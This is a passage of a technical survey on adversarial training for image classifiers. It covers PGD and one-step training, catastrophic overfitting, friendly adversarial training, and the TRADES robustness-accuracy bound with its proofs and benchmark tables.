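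With a larger MNIST network and ε = 0.3, PGD training gave 98.8% clean accuracy, compared with 99.2% for standard training. The strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 89.3%. Only 3 of the 32 filters in that network's first layer were active, and each set pixels below some threshold to zero, which erases small changes to the blank background. This shortcut relies on the clear difference in brightness between digit and background in MNIST images, which ordinary photographs lack.

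### Clean accuracy as the training budget grows

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, repeated PGD training with different values of ε and found that clean accuracy generally fell as ε grew. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy. They also tried batches in which half the images were unaltered, to check whether the drop came from leaving out clean images. The table gives robust accuracy against attacks at the same ε used in training.

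| Training ε (ℓ∞) | Clean, all images altered | Robust, all altered | Clean, half altered | Robust, half altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 90.13 | 69.10 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 88.27 | 55.60 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 84.72 | 37.56 |

At 8/255, adding clean images to the training batches recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points, so it mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy.

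Clean accuracy falls faster as the perturbation budget grows. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), clean accuracy after seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 was 88.31% at 2/255, 80.59% at 8/255 and 60.15% at 16/255.

The ℓ2 results from Tsipras and colleagues fit the earlier explanation of the small losses in the 2015 tests. On MNIST, PGD training with the 2015 budget of 1.5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.07 points. On CIFAR-10, a budget of only 0.31 lowered it by 3.8 points, more than twice the drop with the one-step adversary at 0.5, though the networks differ.

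### The cost in computing time

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. An update with k attack steps takes k + 1 pairs of passes instead of one, so seven-step PGD takes eight times the work. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the 2017 CIFAR-10 code on a single graphics card and estimated that the full training run would take about 83 hours.

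Adding attack steps during training brings diminishing returns. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from four steps to eight raised robust accuracy by 2.59 points, while going from ten to sixteen added only 0.51. Training with two large steps can work nearly as well as training with seven small ones. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), the two-step CIFAR-10 model reached 46.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD and the seven-step model reached 47.2%, with almost identical clean accuracy.

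Very short attacks are less dependable, though. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss around training images departed from a linear approximation, and found the gap roughly a hundred times larger after training with one or two PGD steps than after training with four or more. A network can resist a short attack if its loss surface bends so that the first gradients point the wrong way.

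### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They combined this with faster training schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, and trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 17 minutes.

Small changes to the training attack determined whether one-step training worked. These CIFAR-10 networks all used ε = 8/255 and the faster techniques, and were tested against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

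| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

In Wong and colleagues' results, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than the best one-step version and 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. These results only partly support their conclusion that one-step training was as effective as PGD training and that defenders do not need strong adversaries during training.

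They named the sudden failures catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero while the network still resists the one-step attack. (Robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy, is a separate problem.) A random start may only postpone the collapse, which moved from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by varying the adversarial examples, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that variety was not crucial. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate. With larger perturbation budgets, the approximation fails again and the collapse returns.

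*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks a collapse in one-step adversarial training almost batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack had stopped producing useful adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on clean images. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Moving the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% or more of the robustness. The training loss therefore gave almost no signal to pull the weights back.

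*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a planted trigger instead of the image's content. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's measurements, which locate the change in the weights but don't show what the network now responds to.

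Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. This fails for plain FGSM training because the average deteriorates too, so Pan added penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of the four runs that used them, but four runs are too few to show that collapses have become rare.

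One-step methods now nearly match multi-step training on small networks. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same network and settings for each. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging reached 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, and took 7,027 seconds. NuAT, the most robust one-step method, reached 80.98% clean accuracy and 50.10% under AutoAttack in 2,937 seconds. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, NuAT's AutoAttack accuracy fell to 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging.

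### Training on milder adversarial examples

Strong attacks may also produce poor training examples. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) found that using FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs produced a more robust network than using PGD throughout. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued that PGD often pushes an image far across the decision boundary, among images of another class. The network must then fit overlapping examples with different labels, which distorts the boundary and lowers clean accuracy. They saw this overlap in the inner layers of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

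Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD soon after the network makes a mistake. The attack takes τ more steps after the first misclassification, or runs to its usual limit if there is none. In the two-pixel example above, suppose the network errs once the loss exceeds 1.2. With τ = 0, the attack stops after the second step, at a loss of 1.22, instead of continuing to 1.3. As training proceeds, the examples automatically become harder because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Stopping early also saves computation.

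A wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 8/255 had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues compared this with 87.30% and 45.80% for ordinary PGD training, but they took those figures from an earlier paper, so differences in the training recipe may explain part of the gain. Their experiments with τ are better evidence. As τ rose above 2, clean accuracy continued to fall while robust accuracy stayed about level, which suggests that the last steps of a full attack reduce clean accuracy and add little robustness.

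Friendly training also worked with larger perturbation budgets. Ordinary PGD training failed on CIFAR-10 when the training ε exceeded about 0.06, but friendly training at 16/255 (about 0.063) gave 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was four points higher than the 2017 result, at nearly the same clean accuracy. But friendly training's 89.34% clean accuracy is still almost six points below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from standard training of a similar network, so Zhang and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy.

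Later methods vary the budget. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets each image's budget according to the network's confidence on that image. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws budgets at random from a range that includes zero. One of its wide CIFAR-10 networks had 94.19% accuracy on clean images, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. Both clean accuracies are far higher than PGD training at a fixed 8/255 gave in 2017, but the two results differ only in the weight on clean images, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from mixing budgets.

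## The 2019 bound on robust error

PGD training minimises a single worst-case loss, which does not separate a model's mistakes on unaltered images from those an attacker causes. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) separated the two and bounded their sum with a smooth loss. The bound led them to TRADES, a training method that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how much predictions change when the image is altered within ε. (A different Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training.)

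### Natural error and boundary error

The theory covers two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The model computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so it is correct when f(x)y is positive. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack, or 100% minus clean accuracy. The robust error is the share for which some x′ within ε of x has f(x′)y ≤ 0. The boundary error is the share that the model classifies correctly but that have a neighbour x′ within ε with f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, meaning that x′ lies on or across the decision boundary. The three are related by

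$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

If an input x counts towards the robust error and the model misclassifies x itself, x counts towards the natural error. If the model instead classifies x correctly, f(x) has the same sign as y, so a neighbour x′ with f(x′)y ≤ 0 also has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, and x counts towards the boundary error. The two cases can't overlap, so the robust error is the sum of the natural and boundary errors.

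The same split works with ten classes. On the RobustBench figures given earlier, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9%, a boundary error of 43.1% and a robust error of 56.0%. For the standard network the figures are 5.2%, 94.8% and 100%. Adversarial training more than doubled the natural error and more than halved the boundary error. (The boundary errors are lower estimates, since an attack can miss.)

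### Labels that alternate

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the two errors conflict. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
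| Follows the labels up to 0.4, then always positive | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Always positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The classifier that follows every label makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. The input 0.37 is positive, for example, and a shift of 0.08 takes it to 0.29, where the classifier answers negative. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can make it worse. (The middle row is an added illustration.)

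No classifier can have a robust error below one half on this distribution. Each x in a negative strip has a partner, x + ε, in the positive strip to its right. A classifier that is robustly correct at x must label every point within ε of x as negative, including x + ε, which is positive. It can therefore be robustly correct on at most one input of each pair.

The conflict arises because a perturbation within the budget can change the true label. The usual budgets are probably too small for that, so the example alone does not explain why CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy.

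### Calibrated losses and the ψ-transform

Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce both errors by gradient descent, so they needed a surrogate loss φ, applied to f(x)y, whose value puts an upper limit on the number of mistakes.

Suppose a share η of the inputs at some point x are positive. A score α at that point has the expected loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

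Let H(η) be the lowest value of this loss over all scores, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is larger than H(η) whenever η is not one half, so that a score with the wrong sign always has a higher loss than the best score.

For the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), with η = 0.8, the expected loss is 1 − 0.6α for scores α between −1 and 1. The best score is 1, with a loss of 0.4, and the best score that is not positive is 0, with a loss of 1, so the gap is 0.6. Answering negative instead of positive also raises the error rate at this point by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. In general, if a wrong answer adds θ = |2η − 1| to the error rate, it adds at least θ to the expected hinge loss.

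The ψ-transform records this relation for any calibrated loss. It is the largest convex function ψ(θ) that never exceeds H⁻ − H at η = (1 + θ)/2. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had proved in 2006 that

$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi$$

Here R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier can reach. The inequality holds at each point by the definition of ψ. It also holds on average because ψ is convex, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality).

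The choice of loss affects how strong a guarantee the inequality gives. The last column below gives the largest possible excess natural error when the average surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Excess natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 1% |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 1% |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14.1% |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1−θ)log₂(1−θ) + ½(1+θ)log₂(1+θ) | 11.8% |

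Most networks train on cross-entropy, whose two-class form, the logistic loss, has one of the weaker guarantees. Near the minimum, the excess error can shrink only as the square root of the excess loss. Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that, according to earlier theory, smooth convex losses with curvature generally cannot do better.

### The upper bound

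Theorem 3.1 combines the error identity with the 2006 inequality. For any distribution, any classifier f and any λ > 0,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi\big) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

$$\le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

The proof of the first inequality uses the identity to replace the robust error with natural error plus boundary error, then uses the inverse of ψ to bound how far the natural error exceeds its minimum.

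The second inequality replaces the boundary error with a smooth penalty. If a correctly classified input x lies within ε of the boundary, it has a neighbour x′ with f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. The surrogate loss is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, so the penalty for that input is at least 1. The penalty for every other input is at least 0. The average penalty over all inputs is therefore at least the boundary error.

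The theorem as printed requires only φ(0) ≥ 1, but this last argument works only if φ is also at least 1 for negative inputs. All four losses in the table satisfy this stronger condition. The logistic loss does so because it uses base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms it would be 0.69 at zero.

The penalty contains no labels. It compares the model's score at x with its score at x′, so it can be large for an input the model already gets wrong, even though such an input has no boundary error. The parameter λ sets how sharply the penalty separates safe inputs from vulnerable ones. Suppose three correctly classified inputs all have a score of 1, and the lowest scores within ε of them are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Only the last input is vulnerable, so the boundary error is one third. The hinge penalties are:

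| λ | Lowest score 1 | Lowest score 0.5 | Lowest score −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

A large λ penalises safe inputs, and a small λ exaggerates the cost of vulnerable ones.

### In what sense the bound is the tightest

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls this the tightest possible upper bound that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. The claim rests on Theorem 3.2, which applies to calibrated losses that fall to zero as the score grows. For any θ between 0 and 1 and any small tolerance, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which R_rob − R*_nat equals θ and the bound holds with equality to within that tolerance.

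The proof uses two input points and a classifier that answers negative everywhere. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, 80% of the labels at each point are positive, and the score is −0.01. The classifier's error is 0.8 and the best possible error is 0.2, so the left side of the bound is 0.6. The expected hinge loss is 1.006 and its minimum is 0.4, so the accuracy term is 0.606. The penalty is zero when λ is below 0.0001, so the right side is also 0.606. A score closer to zero would bring the two sides even closer.

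This classifier never changes its answer, so it has no boundary error. The construction shows that ψ⁻¹ cannot be improved for all distributions at once, as the 2006 result already did. It doesn't show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error when that error is large, as it is for CIFAR-10 networks. "Tightest" also doesn't mean that no smaller bound exists, because the middle expression in Theorem 3.1, which contains the boundary error itself, is never larger than the final one.

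The bound can be loose even in the alternating example. With the hinge loss, λ = 1 and scores of +1 and −1, it equals 2 for the classifier that follows every label and 1 for the constant classifier. Both values are twice the true robust error, and a bound of 2 is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues argued that the PGD objective, the average of the largest φ(f(x′)y) within ε, might not tightly bound robust error in complex problems. In this example, the PGD objective has the same value as their bound for each classifier, so their bound is no tighter.

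To test the bound, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 3 apart, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. They took R*_nat and R*_φ to be zero because a standard network made no errors on unperturbed images. They estimated the worst-case terms with 20-step PGD. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068 across four values of λ from 2 to 5, which they described as very small.

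The difference is small mainly because both sides of the bound are small. Robust accuracy was between 99.34% and 99.43%, so the left side was 0.0057 to 0.0066, and the bound was about twice the true value. At λ = 2, the left side was 0.0057 and the right side was about 0.0124. The accuracy term contributed 0.0007 of the right side, and the penalty contributed the rest. A factor of two matters little when the error is 0.6%, but for a network with a robust error of 56%, it could push the bound above 100%.

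### What the theorem leaves open about the trade-off

Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound on how far the robust error can exceed the best natural error, but no lower bound on either error. It therefore does not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, although readers often take it that way. The identity does not imply a trade-off either, because natural error and boundary error can both be zero when the classes are more than 2ε apart, as with the linear classifiers discussed earlier. The 2019 paper's opening illustration shows two decision boundaries that both classify all the training points correctly, one more robustly than the other.

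The proof that robustness and accuracy can conflict relies only on the alternating example. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed another example, with Gaussian features. Both show that a trade-off can exist, but whether it exists for photographs depends on how the classes are arranged in the space of images.

Zhang and colleagues also presented the bound as a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples, which they attributed to much of the data lying near the decision boundary. This explanation nearly restates the definition of boundary error, and it does not address why training puts the boundary near so much of the data.

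An appendix to the paper comes closer to showing that some loss of robustness is unavoidable. For certain smooth, bell-shaped distributions, any classifier that labels half of the inputs positive has at least a constant times ε of the inputs within ε of its boundary when ε is small. A flat boundary achieves the minimum. The result assumes that inputs fill the space without gaps. If the classes are well separated, a classifier can avoid this loss by placing its boundary in the gap between them.

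### Surrogate losses when an attacker is present

Theorem 3.1 compares the robust error with the best natural error, but in the alternating example every classifier's robust error exceeds the best natural error by at least one half. A comparison with the best robust error, R*_rob, would be more useful because it would show whether a training method approaches the most robust classifier. Later theorists studied when minimising a worst-case surrogate loss also minimises robust error, a property called adversarial consistency.

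Common convex losses are not always adversarially consistent. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) showed a related failure for linear classifiers with convex losses, including the hinge and logistic losses, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended the result to neural networks. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) then proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

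In a simple counterexample, which Frank restates, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so an attacker can move any input to the centre. A classifier gives a score of +0.01 everywhere except at the exact centre, where the score is −0.01. An attacker can give every input a score of the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. But the scores are so close to zero that the worst-case hinge loss is 1.01 for every input, and the lowest possible average is 1. Training could therefore get within 1% of the minimum loss and still produce a classifier with 100% robust error.

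Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, showed that a loss avoids this exactly when, on an input equally likely to belong to either class, some non-zero score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. A convex loss φ cannot meet this condition, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The ρ-margin loss meets it. This loss is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ and stays there, so on such an input a score of ρ has an expected loss of one half, while a score of zero has a loss of 1. Its flat stretches give no gradient, which makes it harder to train with.

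Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, suggested that inconsistent losses may explain the persistent gap between clean and robust accuracy. Frank's results make this less likely as a general explanation. For data with a smooth density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification loses that consistency under attack only if every optimal attack leaves some inputs equally likely to belong to either class. Two bell curves of equal width meet this condition when their centres are no more than 2ε apart. The alternating strips also meet it, because their best robust error is one half, which means that the optimal attack leaves every input equally likely to belong to either class.

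When the classes are at least 2ε apart, the worst-case convex loss used in PGD training bounds the robust error. Every successful attack produces a loss of at least φ(0), so the robust error is at most the average worst-case loss divided by φ(0). A perfectly robust classifier exists in this case, so both the loss and the robust error can be driven towards zero. Frank also proved bounds for noisier data. In one example, 25% of the labels are positive on one side of a wide gap and 75% on the other, and the robust error exceeds its minimum by at most about 5.2 times the excess hinge loss.

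Convex losses can also work if the threshold is changed. In the counterexample, predicting positive only for scores above 0.5 gives every input the same label and halves the classifier's robust error. Frank cites a proof that convex losses have a robust guarantee if the threshold is chosen after training.

### Restricted models and more than two classes

These results place no restriction on the classifier, but training searches only a limited family, such as linear classifiers or networks with one architecture. Awasthi and colleagues proved that minimising the TRADES loss over linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1 can fail to find a perfectly robust classifier in that family, whatever the value of λ.

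A small example with λ = 1, the logistic loss in natural logarithms and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 shows how. Suppose 90% of the positive inputs are at (0.9, 0) and 10% are at (−0.3, 0.5), with the negative inputs as their mirror images. Weights of (0.5, 0.87) classify every input robustly, while weights of (1, 0) misclassify a tenth of them. But the average TRADES loss is about 0.82 for (1, 0) and above 0.96 for any weights that classify every input robustly. This is because (1, 0) gives the common inputs larger scores, which lowers the average loss by more than the errors on the rare inputs raise it. The penalty does little to correct this, because it doesn't use the labels and is as low for a consistently wrong answer as for a consistently right one.

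The example depends on the fixed length of the weights. A deep network can raise its scores on both groups at once, so the theorem is weaker evidence about deep networks. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledged that even with linear models, no continuous surrogate loss can be consistent for every distribution, so their own loss needs extra assumptions too.

The 2019 theory also has a gap in its extension to many classes, which Zhang and colleagues called a heuristic. They replaced φ with cross-entropy, moved λ outside the loss and dropped ψ⁻¹, relying on λ to balance the two terms. *THAT* (2021) objects that the tightness result does not hold for many classes. The multi-class penalty sums differences in probability over every class, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the many classes with almost no probability can dominate it.

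Awasthi and colleagues proved a multi-class bound of the kind that Theorem 3.1 lacks, with the best robust error in the model family as its target. Their loss adds up ρ-margin losses over the wrong classes and takes the worst case within the budget. For a model h from a family H,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) - R^*_{\text{rob}}(H) \le R_{\text{sum}}(h) - R^*_{\text{sum}}(H) + M_{\text{sum}} - M_{\text{rob}}$$

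R_sum is the average of this loss. Each M measures how much higher the family's loss is when one model must serve all inputs than when the best model can be chosen separately for each input. Both M terms are zero in some common cases, including when the family contains a perfectly robust model and the loss can reach zero. For training, the researchers replaced the worst-case loss with a smoother upper bound, which is an ordinary loss plus a penalty on changes in the score differences between the correct class and the others. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) extends the approach to a family of losses that includes a form of cross-entropy.

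On CIFAR-10, the largest network that Awasthi and colleagues trained with their loss had 86.63% clean accuracy and 57.46% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES with the same architecture had 85.34% and 57.05%. The gain in robustness is small, and consistency may not have caused it, since the two penalties also differ in strength and form.

All these bounds concern averages over the whole distribution, while training uses a finite sample. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) keeps the split into natural and boundary error but works with scores instead of distances. If the score changes by at most B per unit of distance, a correctly classified input with a score larger than Bε is more than ε from the boundary. The share of inputs that are correctly classified with scores of at most Bε therefore gives an upper estimate of the boundary error.

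Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a limit that no choice of loss can remove. It applies to learners that know the allowed alterations only for their training inputs, among which they counted PGD training and TRADES. In their construction, a coin toss decides whether each ambiguous point is an allowed alteration of a positive or a negative input. These learners must guess the result for pairs of inputs they have not seen, so their expected robust error is at least one sixth, although a learner that knows all the allowed alterations needs no training data. The construction relies on alterations that follow no pattern, whereas a fixed ε-ball around every image applies the same rule to images outside the training set.

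## The TRADES training method and its measured trade-off

TRADES trains a network on a simplified version of the 2019 bound. Its loss has one term for accuracy and one for robustness, and a number, β, sets the balance between them. Training the same network with different values of β measures how much clean accuracy falls as robustness rises.

### From the bound to a loss function

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proposed minimising

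$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

For simplicity, this objective leaves out the bound's ψ⁻¹ and relies on λ to make up for it.

For the hinge loss, the simplification loses nothing because ψ⁻¹(u) = u. For the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ is steep near zero. Reducing the excess loss from 0.04 to 0.01 lowers the bound's accuracy term by about 0.12 but the simplified objective by only 0.03, a ratio of about four. For a reduction from 0.01 to 0.0025, the ratio is about eight. No single λ can match both ratios, so a network that minimises the simplified objective may not minimise the bound.

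With more than two classes, f(X) becomes a list of class probabilities and cross-entropy L replaces φ:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(X),Y\big) + \beta\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda$$

Later papers, such as *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), write the penalty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖p̃) between the predictions on the unaltered and altered images. The cross-entropy version equals this divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the prediction on the unaltered image is. The entropy doesn't depend on X′, so both versions have the same worst alteration, but the cross-entropy version also rewards confident predictions on unaltered images.

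The KL penalty no longer bounds the boundary error. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51, and an allowed alteration lowers it to 0.49. The image counts fully towards the boundary error, but the divergence is only 0.0008, whereas the penalty in the two-class theory is at least 1. Theorem 3.1 therefore motivates the method people use but doesn't guarantee its results.

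### The training algorithm

For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image x to get a starting point x′.
2. It runs K steps of PGD on x′ to raise L(f(x), f(x′)).
3. It updates the parameters to lower the ordinary loss on x plus β times the penalty at the final x′.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a perturbation budget of 0.031.

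The noise is necessary because the penalty is at its minimum when x′ = x. With the KL divergence, the gradient with respect to x′ at that point is

$$-\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k = -\sum_k \nabla p_k = 0$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A search that started at x would therefore never move. Very little noise is enough to start it moving, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient and moves a pixel by the full 0.007 however small the gradient is. PGD training doesn't have this problem, since the gradient of the loss against the correct label is rarely zero at the unaltered image.

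### What the penalty compares

PGD training compares the prediction on x′ with the correct label. TRADES compares the prediction on x′ with the prediction on x, and uses the label only in the ordinary loss. The difference matters most for images the network already misclassifies. The table compares the methods on two images in a two-class problem, assuming for simplicity that both methods find the same alteration.

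| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, unaltered | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the correct class, altered | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| PGD training loss | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| TRADES ordinary loss | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| TRADES penalty (KL), before weighting | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| TRADES loss at β = 6 | 2.23 | 1.88 |

The network classifies image A correctly without the attack but incorrectly with it, and misclassifies image B in both cases. In PGD training, the loss on B is two and a half times the loss on A. In TRADES with β = 6, the loss on A is slightly higher than the loss on B, because the attack changes the network's prediction on A much more.

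The TRADES search can even move an image towards its correct label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the original image and 0.7 on a neighbour, the penalty pulls the two predictions together, even though the neighbour's is more accurate. Only the ordinary loss then pushes the network towards the correct class.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also penalised the difference between a network's outputs on a clean image x and its altered version x′. They noted that ordinary adversarial training gives a network no signal that x′ is more similar to x than to any other image of the same class. Their loss combined cross-entropy on both images with the squared distance between their logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Logit pairing searched for alterations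 that make the network mislabel the image, whereas TRADES measures the difference in probabilities and searches for the alteration that makes this difference largest.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for PGD training on a mixture of clean and altered images. Their attacks had a specific wrong class as the target and took at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a targeted attack for up to 1,000 steps and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The loss surface near the images was sometimes bumpier than a standard network's, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. (Kannan's team replied that their figures came from models they had not released.)

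Engstrom and colleagues criticised logit pairing for applying the ordinary loss to clean images and for using targeted attacks in training, both of which depart from the min-max objective. TRADES also applies its ordinary loss to clean images, but it kept most of its measured robustness in later tests, so applying the loss to clean images can't alone explain why logit pairing failed.

### How clean accuracy falls as β rises

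Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β from 0.1 to 5. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. The last column of the table below shows the robust accuracy gained since the row above, divided by the clean accuracy lost.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
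| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. The step from β = 4 to 5 added only 0.39 points of robust accuracy, about the size of the variation the researchers reported for each setting.

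The split into natural and boundary error shows why the returns diminish. Between β = 4 and β = 5, the boundary error fell by 1.57 points, but the natural error rose by 1.18. Overall robustness therefore improved only slightly, because more mistakes on unaltered images offset most of the reduction in boundary error.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the same range of β, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the drop was small because MNIST is an easier task.

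They also wrote that the sweep verified their theory of the trade-off, but Theorem 3.1 doesn't predict a trade-off. The sweep is better read as a measurement for one network and one training recipe.

### Comparison with earlier methods

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network of the kind that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They also trained it with three earlier penalties, using the same batch size and learning rate. All robust accuracies below were measured under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.031.

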